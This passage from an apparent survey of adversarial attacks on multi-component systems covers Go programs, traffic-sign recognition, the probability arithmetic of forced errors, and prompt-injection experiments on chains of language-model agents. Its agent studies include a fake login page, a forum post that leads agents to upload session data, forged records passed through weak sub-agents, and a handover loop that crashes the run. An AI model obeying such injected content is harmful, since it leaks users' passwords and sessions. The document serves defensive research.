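A simple calculation suggests how both findings can be true. Suppose an attacker wants the model to reveal a secret, and each step of reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. With 100 steps, the chance of at least one mention is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 10 per cent. With 1,000 steps, it is 63 per cent. Any mention leaks the secret if the reasoning is visible, so longer reasoning adds risk. If only the final answer is visible, the extra steps give the model more chances to notice the attack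 and leave the secret out. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may call tools while it reasons, and that attackers have ways to extract hidden reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a further condition, that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can reason its way to the right response only if it can still recognize what the input contains. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so the hypothesis predicts that models which are already robust gain most from extra reasoning. Consistent with this prediction, models that were less robust began to benefit from extra compute when the researchers reduced the attacker's perturbation budget, which kept the altered inputs closer to ordinary ones. The tests included white-box attacks on images, where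 a model's difficulty is often in perceiving the image correctly.

More recently, replayed attacks in the competition worked on Kimi K2 in 35 per cent of cases without reasoning and in 30 per cent with it. That is a modest improvement in one model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with its reasoning switched on.

### Go programs that see further and still lose

Go allows a cleaner test of extra computation, because the rules determine the winner and a program's strength is easy to measure. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The user sets the amount of search, counted in *visits* to possible positions, and more visits make the program stronger against normal opponents.

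Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first successful attack exploited the way games end under one set of scoring rules. With it, the program won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo used no search, but only a little over half when KataGo searched enough to be close to superhuman.

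Their next attack was much more robust. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and misjudge the danger to it until it was too late to save the ring. The attack won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would make a normal game impractically slow. Search can correct a mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences, and here it relied on a network that kept misjudging the positions along the way.

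Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Strong human players also learned its method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. An attacker needed to find only one kind of position that KataGo played badly, and KataGo had become strong by playing against copies of itself, which had little reason to steer the game into such positions.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The researchers then used adaptive attacks, training a new attacker against each defended program. The new attackers won 91 per cent of games against the developers' version, 81 per cent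 against the version from the nine rounds of training and 78 per cent against the transformer.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of it but not the ring in general, much as the spam filters of Howe and colleagues resisted a string at the end of an email but not at the beginning. Some of the defended programs did beat the original attacker, so a developer who tested only against the known attack would have concluded that the problem was solved.

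## How the chance of a forced error changes as components are added

Adding a component to a decision pipeline changes how many parts an attacker has to fool, whereas using a larger model does not. Whether the addition helps the attacker depends on how the system combines the parts' outputs.

Suppose that an attacker can fool each of $k$ parts with probability $p$, independently of the others. If one fooled part is enough, he fails only when every part holds, so his chance of success is

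$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an attacker has a probability $p$ of fooling each of $k$ components, independently of the others. If fooling any one component forces an error, the chance of an error is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 5 per cent, that is 5 per cent for one component, 23 per cent for five and 40 per cent for ten. If the attacker has to fool every component, the chance is $p^k$. With $p$ at 50 per cent, that is 50 per cent for one component, 25 per cent for two and 12.5 per cent for three.

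Adding models to a system can make one kind of forced error less likely and another more likely. Suppose that three models read everything about an applicant, who needs approval from all of them, and that an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling each one. An unqualified applicant who wants to be approved has to fool all three, so he succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a qualified applicant rejected, and can tamper with a web page the models read about her, has to fool only one, so his chance is 87.5 per cent. A fourth model would cut the first attacker's chance to about 6 per cent and raise the second's to about 94 per cent.

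When three models decide by majority vote, the attacker has to fool at least two of them. If his chance of fooling each one is $p$, his chance of forcing an error is $3p^2-2p^3$. Voting therefore cuts a 5 per cent chance to 0.7 per cent and leaves a 50 per cent chance unchanged, but raises a 70 per cent chance to 78 per cent.

Most pipelines mix these cases. If a screener reads four channels and an injection in each has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the attacker gets past the screener 19 per cent of the time. If a recruiter then misses half of the manipulated files, the attacker's overall chance is about 9 per cent. A second recruiter who also has to approve would halve that again, provided they catch half of the manipulated files the first one misses.

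Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars can make hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) briefly showed signs to four commercial vehicle models and then hid them. Three of the four still had the sign in memory a minute later and cleared it only when the car drove past the spot. A sticker meant to hide a real sign therefore has to work every time the car could register the sign, while a poster meant to fake one has to work only once. With five independent chances to register the sign and a 50 per cent chance that the attack works each time, hiding succeeds 3 per cent of the time and faking 97 per cent. These are repeated looks by one model rather than separate components, but the arithmetic is the same.

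Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to three published hiding attacks, which had full access to the models they targeted. On average across distances, the attacks hid a stop sign in 57, 87 and 48 per cent of video frames. The researchers estimated the chances of hiding the sign throughout the approach to it at 7, 45 and 5 per cent. They multiplied the success rates at different distances, which assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently at each.

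### Parts that fail together

Independence is a convenient assumption, and it is often false. A simple way to relax it is to suppose that with probability $c$ all the parts stand or fall together, as if they were one, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two parts is then exactly $c$, and the two chances become

$$cp+(1-c)\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad cp+(1-c)\,p^k$$

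| Correlation $c$ | Any of ten parts, $p=5\%$ | All of three parts, $p=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 50.0% |

When the same inputs tend to fool several components, an attacker who must fool all of them is more likely to succeed, while an attacker who needs to fool only one is less likely to. In the bottom row, any input that fools one component also fools the others, so the second and third checks add no protection.

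Real models are far from the top row. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only $0.75^{20}$ of the applicants, or 0.3 per cent, would have had no interview anywhere. In the simulation, about 20 per cent had none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since 20 models can all be right to reject someone. The researchers therefore also looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

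Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models as judges of which of two responses is better. In their main group of ten judges, the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between errors was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For the ten judges, the effective number is about 3.5. An employer could add any number of judges at the same correlation without raising it above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 4.8. Three leading models from different companies were each over 90 per cent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures lost statistical information and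 doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

Adding weaker judges can help because they tend to make mistakes on different cases from stronger ones. Errors by the leading models had a correlation of 0.07 with errors by small open models, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Adding a different type of judge doesn't reliably have this benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) paired language models with another type of judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

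An attacker doesn't have to wait for ordinary errors like these to coincide, and can instead look for inputs that have already beaten a strong model. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, so adding any one of those models as a second check would have stopped 19 to 56 per cent of them. An attacker can also search for one input that exploits several parts at once. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* did this with an image-resizing program and the classifier that receives its output, and most existing defences for the resizing step were ineffective against the combined attack. If an attacker can search against all the parts together, multiplying the success rates of separate attacks underestimates the chance of a forced error.

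### The weakest part

Real parts also differ in how easy they are to fool. Suppose that a pipeline has ten parts, that fooling any one is enough, and that an attacker succeeds 1 per cent of the time against nine of them and 60 per cent of the time against the tenth. The average is about 7 per cent, but an attacker who knows which part is weakest succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Trying the other nine as well raises his chance only to 63 per cent. If the employer added ten more parts as hard to fool as those nine, the average would fall by nearly half, but the attacker would still succeed 60 per cent of the time against the weakest part.

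A second reason why adding parts can help an attacker, even one who gets a single attempt, is that the weakest of several parts is likely to be weaker than a single part would be. If each part's chance of being forced into an error is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent, that chance will average about 9 per cent for the weakest of ten parts, compared with 5 per cent for a single part.

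When the attacker has to fool every part, the strongest part limits the chance of success, and the average can again mislead. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign attacks in a simulated car. The best attack hid the sign from a detector in 71 per cent of frames, yet the car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The detector passes its results to a tracker, which drops an object only after it goes undetected for several frames in a row (six in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software).

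For one attack, the critical stretch was about 15 to 20 metres from the sign, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to brake. The attack worked in only 13 per cent of frames there, so its chance of hiding the sign in all of six given frames was about four in a million. The researchers then redesigned it to concentrate on the distances that affect braking. Its average success rate over all distances rose from 53 to 70 per cent, but its rate at 15 to 20 metres rose to 94 per cent, which gave it a 69 per cent chance of hiding the sign in six given frames. The car then drove past the sign without stopping in all ten runs at that speed.

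The simulation dropped detections at random, at rates measured outdoors. On a real road, missed detections probably come in clusters, which would make the tracker more likely to lose the object, so the original attacks may be more harmful than they looked. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks and defences for self-driving software, found that 74.6 per cent of the work had tested only individual components, not the whole system.

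### Attacking a state machine

A self-driving car makes decisions continually, and one wrong decision may matter only because of what it makes possible next. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, model such a system as a *state machine*, a list of the conditions the system can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. Their example is a car with six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing and parking. Each state has its own learned models for choosing the next action, such as a curb detector for parking.

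The attacker wants the car to reach a target state, such as stopped. He knows the state machine but has only limited knowledge of the models, so the paper describes his power over them with probabilities. In state $s$, he can force the action he wants, $a^\dagger$, with probability $\alpha_{s,a^\dagger}$. Without interference, the car takes action $a$ with probability $P(a\mid s)$, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that this action leads to. If he tries to force $a^\dagger$, the chance that the car moves to state $s'$ is

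$$\tilde T(s,a^\dagger,s')=\alpha_{s,a^\dagger}\mathbf 1[T(s,a^\dagger)=s']+(1-\alpha_{s,a^\dagger})\sum_a P(a\mid s)\,\mathbf 1[T(s,a)=s']$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false. The first term covers a successful attack, and the second covers a failed one, after which the car does what it would have done without the attack.

This makes the attacker's problem a *Markov decision process*, in which someone chooses an action in each state and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and action. A solution is a *policy*, which gives the best attack for every state. The attacker earns a reward of 1 for each step the car spends in the target state, multiplied by a discount factor once for each step he waits. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away is worth 0.81 and one five steps away is worth 0.59, so he prefers to reach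 the target state early.

Suppose that the target is two moves away and the attacker can force each move with probability 0.2. Left alone, the system makes the first move with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.3, so it reaches the target in two steps 3 per cent of the time. Under attack, the chances are

$$0.2+0.8\times0.1=0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2+0.8\times0.3=0.44$$

and their product is about 12 per cent. If the attacker had to force both moves himself, he would succeed only 4 per cent of the time. The rest comes from runs in which at least one of his attempts failed and the system made the move anyway. The all-parts formula leaves these runs out, so it can badly understate the risk in a system that sometimes does part of the attacker's work for him.

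An attacker who can attack only one move does better to attack the first. This raises the chance of reaching the target to 8.4 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the second, because the system rarely makes the first move by itself. Repeated passes also help the attacker. If the system passes through the starting state ten times and each pass is independent, it reaches the target at least once 26 per cent of the time without an attack and 73 per cent of the time with an attack.

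The main finding of Choi and colleagues is that the best attack in one state depends on weaknesses in others. Suppose that a car is keeping its lane, and the attacker can push it into decelerating with probability 0.6 or into parking with probability 0.4. From there, he can make it stop with probability 0.2 if it is decelerating and 0.5 if it is parking. Ignoring moves the car makes by itself, the first route works 12 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, so the harder first push is the better one. (One sentence in the paper favours the state with the *smaller* chance of a forced stop, which appears to be a slip.)

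If engineers make the parking models more robust and cut the chance of a forced error there from 0.5 to 0.2, the attack through parking succeeds only 8 per cent of the time. The attacker then switches to the attack through deceleration, which still succeeds 12 per cent of the time. His best attack on a car that is keeping its lane has changed, even though the engineers haven't changed the lane-keeping models.

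How the car normally responds to hazards also matters. A fake obstacle may be enough to stop a car that tends to slow down for them, but if the car tends to steer around them, the attacker may have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

In this model, adding a state that lies on every route to the target usually makes the attacker's job harder, because he needs one more move. If the new state instead opens another route and the system's normal behaviour stays the same, his job gets no harder, because he can ignore that route. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how easy a system is to attack.

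The paper is work in progress and demonstrates no attack on a real system. The user must supply the model's probabilities, and measuring them would be most of the work of applying it to a real car. The model also assumes that an attack either produces the intended action or has no effect, but a real attack might cause some other action that nobody planned. *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used the same general method, a Markov decision process, to plan attacks with uncertain success.

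### Entangled components

These calculations all assume that adding a component leaves the weaknesses of the others unchanged. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave reasons to doubt this, although they were writing about the cost of maintaining learned systems, not attacks. They argue that learned models mix their inputs together, which they call *entanglement* and sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Adding, removing or altering one input can therefore change how much weight the model gives to all the rest.

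If an employer adds public profiles to a résumé screener's inputs and retrains it, the new model may rely less on employment dates and more on endorsements, which an applicant's friends can write. Results from testing the old model against manipulated résumés may not hold for the new one, even for applicants who have no profile.

The effects can spread from one model to the next. Engineers sometimes train a second model to correct the first one's output for a slightly different task, and Sculley and colleagues warn that improving the first can then make the whole system worse. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling anyone. If a payroll program reads the screener's scores to suggest starting salaries, the cashier's injected sentence could get him both an interview and a higher offer. His chance of fooling the screener doesn't change, but one forced error now corrupts two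 decisions, including one that the risk assessor didn't know about.

Entanglement also affects groups of models that check one another. If an attacker has to fool two models, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being fooled, he succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the employer then replaces one with a better model that is fooled only 20 per cent of the time, but always by attacks that also fool the other, the attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Sculley and colleagues describe the same danger for ordinary errors. Kim and colleagues found that better models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the danger is realistic.

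Entanglement can hinder the attacker too, since a change that spoils the employer's tests can equally spoil an input that he spent weeks preparing.

### What added parts cost the attacker

An attacker who doesn't know what a component does may waste most of their effort. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) attacked an image classifier using only its decisions. When they added one ordinary step in front of it, such as resizing or compression, the average change the attack had to make to an image grew from 3.7 to 28.5 on their scale. Many of the attack's test images differed only in details that the new step removed, so the attacker learned nothing about the classifier from them.

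The researchers overcame this protection by working out which step the system used, often with only a few hundred queries, and adapting their attack to it. The adapted attack did as well as an attack on the classifier alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found similarly limited protection when the attacker didn't know which bytes of a file the model read. The attacks transferred poorly at first, but nearly all of them worked once the attacker made larger changes.

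Making an attack work across many conditions can be harder than learning how the target system works. A patch on a stop sign has to work while the sign grows in the car's view, and a patch that covers more sizes may do worse at each. In another simulation, Wang, Luo and colleagues designed one patch for signs between 30 and 100 pixels and another for signs between 30 and 416. At 15 to 20 metres, the first hid the sign 81 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. Knowing the pipeline is useful partly because the attacker can then ignore some conditions, as with the redesigned attack that concentrated on braking distances.

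Attackers often succeed without knowing a system's design. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that nearly every attack it reviewed required no prior knowledge of the system. The sample probably makes attackers look more capable than they are, since researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, but it shows that a complicated system can be vulnerable to people who have never seen its design.

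The average effort per attack also falls with repeated use, because an attacker who has learned how a system works can reuse that knowledge until the system changes. A business that prepared files for a thousand applicants to the same employer could use the results of the same few hundred queries for all of them, if it had some way to test the files.

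## Experiments on chains of language-model agents

An employer could split its résumé screener into three language-model agents: one to read the applicant's file and website, one to check the claims and one to give the score. The cashier might then have to fool all three, or he might need to fool only the first, which would pass its error on. The formulas for combined components can't determine which is more likely, because that depends on what each agent does with the previous one's report.

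*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) describes several properties of agent teams that could help an attacker. Every agent that reads outside material gives the attacker another place to put text. Agents may accept claims from one another that they would question on a web page. Each agent has only partial context, so the scoring agent's context may not show that a claim came from the applicant's own site. Repeated summaries can also drop details, so "According to his website, he has a doctorate" may become "he has a doctorate" by the time it reaches the last agent. The other properties concern coordination. An attacker could, for example, split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately, or trap agents in an endless series of handovers.

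### One agent against a team

Malla and Siby built a simulated web to measure how much these properties matter. In one version, a single agent had every tool. In the other, a dispatcher assigned the task to one of five specialists, such as a shopper or a file handler, and only a separate credential manager could see the user's saved passwords. Both versions used the same model, task, tools and browser, and differed only in how they divided the work. The attacker controlled only some of the web content.

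In one attack, an email contained a product link that led to a fake Amazon login page at a different address. The attack succeeded if the user's real password reached the attacker. In the other, a checkout page failed with a session error, and a forum post written by the attacker recommended fixing it by uploading the user's session data to a site the attacker ran. That data could let someone else take over the session. The researchers ran 12 trials each with standard prompts, prompts with extra security rules, and an added planning step, so every figure below covers 36 trials.

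| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, team | Session theft, one agent | Session theft, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Averaged over the four models, splitting the work among several agents raised the attack success rate from 77 to 90 per cent for the fake login and from 48 to 62 per cent for session theft. Most of the increase came from GPT-5.4 on the fake login and Sonnet 4.6 on session theft, the two cases in which a single agent had usually resisted. Where a single agent nearly always failed, the success rate had little room to rise. Some of the other differences are too small to interpret, such as GPT-5.4's rise from 58 to 67 per cent on session theft, which is a difference of three trials.

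With GPT-5.2, by contrast, session theft worked much less often against the team than against the single agent. The logs show that the agents made mistakes that blocked the attack, rather than detecting it. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on GPT teams, an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, although another agent in the team had it. In other runs, an agent summarised the forum post without reading its contents, so the attacker's instructions never reached the team. These mistakes would stop a legitimate task just as easily, and GPT-5.2 never warned the user about the attack.

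The extra security rules cut session theft to zero for three of the four single agents, but for only one of the four teams. Single agents with these rules often stopped before reaching the forum post, while teams read it about as often as they did without the rules. Malla and Siby plausibly attribute this to partial context, but moving from one agent to a team changed all the properties at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused the difference.

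### A strong model that relies on a weaker one

Every agent in those teams used the same model, but developers often give routine reading to a cheaper one. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this arrangement in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding tools in which a main model can delegate work to sub-agents. They paired Claude Opus 5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

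The main model had to use a folder of files to answer a question about a fictional event. The folder held a genuine record and at least one forgery that contradicted it. A careful reader could notice that the forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference number that every genuine record had. The main model either searched the folder itself or had to rely on a sub-agent's report. Wang and Mannby counted how often a model that answered correctly without the forgery gave the attacker's answer when the forgery was present. Each figure is out of 180 questions, and a dash marks a combination they didn't test.

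| Tool and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries | 99 | – | 122 | – |
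| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegating the search did no harm when the sub-agent was as strong as the main model, but with a weaker sub-agent the system lost much of the protection the main model would have provided by itself. This suggests that the main cause was the sub-agent's weakness, not delegation itself.

The paper's title overstates the result, though. Against several forgeries in Claude Code, the pair of models made 75 errors, far more than the strong model alone but far fewer than the weak one. Delegation also did little harm where the strong model was already failing, as Codex was with the correction notice. After Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from that notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times alone and 173 times through a sub-agent. Delegating therefore does much harm only when a careful reader would catch the forgery and a careless one would miss it.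 Wang and Mannby deliberately made forgeries of this kind, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a typical forgery would work.

The protection may have disappeared because Haiku's reports to Opus often failed to mention that a reference number was missing. With several forgeries in the folder, Opus noticed the missing number every time it opened the files itself, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. Opus gave the wrong answer after 22 per cent of the reports that mentioned it and 64 per cent of those that didn't. However, there was no clear link of this kind for the archivist's note, so these omissions may be only part of the explanation. Opus also took about half as many steps when it delegated, so it had fewer chances to check anything.

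Models accepted a false report more often when it came back as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 trials) than when identical text came as a message from another agent (18 of 39). A filter that examined only the wording couldn't distinguish the two.

### An aggregator without the source

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain in which an attacker argued with a worker agent, and the worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator. The aggregator gave the final answer without seeing the attack or the original passage. With an honest worker, five aggregators made no errors on 780 questions. Under attack, the worker gave in on 757 of them, and the aggregator repeated the worker's error in 751 of those cases (99 per cent). When the researchers also gave the aggregator the original passage, it made no errors, although the workers were still fooled.

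The 99 per cent figure is less surprising than it looks, because the aggregator had no way to discover the error. The facts were fictional and it had only one report. A human editor in the same position would probably have repeated the error too. The experiment is better evidence about the design of the chain than about how easily the models are misled. An aggregator without independent evidence adds a stage but does little to stop an attacker, so the whole chain fails about as often as the worker does.

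Access to the source may help less in practice than it did here, where the source was a short passage with a clear answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of agent systems that nobody had attacked. The typical error passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. In 90 per cent of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents didn't use it. The study looked only at failed runs, so it can't show how often such evidence prevented failure in others.

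In résumé screening, the attack starts in the source document, the résumé itself. If the scoring agent read the cashier's file, it could check an earlier agent's summary, but it would also be directly exposed to any instructions hidden in the file. Access to the source has a clearer benefit when the attacker can reach the worker but not the source, as in Wang and Mannby's chain.

An error can also stop partway along a chain. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes errors that pass to the next agent from errors that the next agent corrects, and also covers cases where an agent wrongly overrides a correct answer. In a small group-chat test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it.

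In a test outside the simulated chain, Wang and Mannby tried two verifiers on a system that had made 15 errors in 40 runs without one. The first required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and errors fell to 3. The second was told only that the files might be unreliable, and errors fell to 1. Forty runs are too few to rank the verifiers. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the error rate run from about 3 to 20 per cent for the first and from below 1 to 13 per cent for the second. The test therefore does not settle whether a verifier needs the original record or only a warning that the files might be unreliable.

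### Which layouts spread errors

How much harm a false report does also depends on which agents can communicate. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) compared several layouts, including a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, and a mesh, in which every agent can message every other. One task was a customer-service decision, such as whether to approve a refund. One agent could see the purchase records, another had the refund policy, and a supervisor took part in the decision. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false information and counted how many correct decisions became wrong.

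On average, this worked about 35 per cent of the time in the chain and 10 per cent in the mesh. A fact in a chain has only one route to the final decision. In a mesh, the agent that receives a false message may also receive others that contradict it. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they looked at who held the information, with an average success rate of at most about 7 per cent when the agents debated a question that all of them could read. Adding agents can therefore limit errors if it gives the system more independent access to the facts.

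These are averages per channel, and a chain of five agents has 4 channels while a mesh has 20. An attack on a typical decision would therefore succeed through about 1.4 channels in the chain and 2 in the mesh. An attacker who could find those channels would succeed more often than the averages suggest. Across the layouts, the most vulnerable fifth of channels accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks on the customer-service task.

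An attacker may not be able to reach those channels. In one layout, corrupting messages between internal agents worked about 70 per cent of the time, but an outsider would first have had to compromise an internal agent or intercept its messages. Channels that carried customer messages or customer-controlled records were easier to reach, but attacks on them worked only 5 to 18 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues tested the systems without their defence and limited the attacker to channels he could realistically reach, attacks succeeded about 5 per cent of the time in the chain and 4 per cent in the mesh, so the mesh lost almost all of its large advantage over the chain. Attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time in a hub, where all messages pass through a central agent.

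Random mistakes also build up faster in a chain. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models each agent as adding a small, independent error to a number. Averaging the outputs of $k$ agents at each step divides the typical error by $\sqrt{k}$, so four agents should halve it. The measurements closely matched this prediction, with errors about twice as large in a chain as in a mesh or a star, another layout with a central agent. Averaging doesn't cancel deliberate errors in the same way. If an attacker adds 8 to one of four numbers, their average rises by 2, and if all four agents read a false page that adds 8 to each number, the average rises by 8.

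*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats the spread of errors more like an infection. Its model separates how easily each agent accepts an error from how much the layout exposes it to agents that already have the error. The model closely matched the observed spread in a star, a chain, a mesh and a layered system. However, the researchers had fitted it to those systems, so the match doesn't show that it could predict how errors would spread in a new one.

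Errors last longer when agents share a memory. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, points out that information stored in a shared memory can affect later tasks even after someone has removed its source. If the first résumé agent saves "doctorate confirmed" to a shared record, deleting the cashier's file doesn't correct the record.

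### Attacks that need several agents

A successful attack on a team of agents doesn't show that working as a team caused the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the user's password to the fake login page in every trial, whether it worked alone or in a team. Yang and colleagues call this an inherited effect. They call an effect amplified if it can occur with one agent but interaction between agents makes it more likely or more harmful, as happened with GPT-5.4 on the same task. Other effects require several agents. For example, two harmless-looking pieces of text may become a harmful instruction only when agents combine them, and secretly coordinating votes takes at least two agents.

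Malla and Siby built an attack of the last sort, the Telephone Loop. A shopping agent looking for product reviews reached an attacker's site that prompted it for its role and instructed it to involve a second agent. The second agent then visited another of the attacker's sites, which instructed it to hand a task back to the shopping agent. With each agent waiting for the other, the run crashed. This happened in 83 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2, 69 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and 50 per cent with GPT-5.4. It never happened with Sonnet 4.6, which warned the user in 92 per cent of runs.

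The crash prevented a decision rather than forcing a particular wrong one. It also depended on how CrewAI, the software that connected the agents, handled unfinished requests. A program that detected circular handovers could stop this attack without making any of the models more robust, but it wouldn't help with the false reports in Wang and Mannby's chain, where each handover was normal.

Boundaries between agents can also leave gaps in a defence that works within each one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested teams in which CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, protected each agent separately. CaMeL cut successful attacks almost to zero, but in every attack that still succeeded, the injected text had passed from one agent to another.

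Few studies test a single agent alongside a multi-agent system, so it is hard to tell whether the system amplifies an effect or only inherits it. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of effects that can occur with one agent, but only six included a single-agent test. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time before the researchers added defences. That figure alone doesn't show whether one agent would have done better or worse. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that success rates differed more between types of attack than between models, and concluded that the structure of the pipeline matters most. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because changing the attack isn't the same as changing the structure.

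### Simulated tasks and deployed pipelines

Most of these experiments start with part of the attack already in place. Li and colleagues put false messages directly into the channels. Wang and Mannby planted the forgeries and made the main model delegate. In Malla and Siby's fake-login test, the user asked the agent to follow the attacker's link, so it reached the page in all 288 runs. The results therefore estimate how often an attack works once it reaches the system, but such attacks might seldom reach a deployed pipeline.

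The simulations also leave out ordinary safeguards. Malla and Siby's agents could read saved passwords and type them into any page. A password manager that fills in a password only at the address where the user saved it would not have entered the Amazon password on the fake site, whatever the agents had concluded. In the hiring pipeline, a recruiter might ask to see the doctorate certificate.

Simulations can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, none of 949 injected tasks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. The researchers warn that the result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since people who adapted their attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested in large studies.

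A deployed pipeline may also include agents that the employer doesn't control. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and systems that operate openly on the internet. Most of the experiments resemble the first kind. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 kept the same agents throughout, and the other two let a single administrator's system add a few. An employer can give its own scoring agent access to the original documents, but if an outside company's agent checks the references, the employer may receive only that agent's conclusion, like the aggregator that never saw the source.

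## Experiments that add components as a defence

Operators add some components to make manipulation harder. The employer could have several different models vote on each résumé, strip suspicious material from the file before any model reads it, or install a detector that sends odd files to a person. Carmakers combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If an attacker has to beat every layer and the layers fail independently, each new layer reduces the chance of success, so the added complexity should make forced errors rarer. Each kind of layer depends on a different assumption for this to work.

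An *ensemble* combines the answers of several models by voting or averaging. Using one as a defence assumes that an input that fools one model won't fool most of the others. *ATHENA* (2020) argues for large ensembles of weak defences. Each defence transforms the image in its own way, then classifies it with a model trained on images transformed the same way. The researchers found it hard to pick two or three transformations that worked against every attack. But different transformations failed against different attacks, so the researchers expected a large and varied ensemble to make up for the weaknesses of individual defences.

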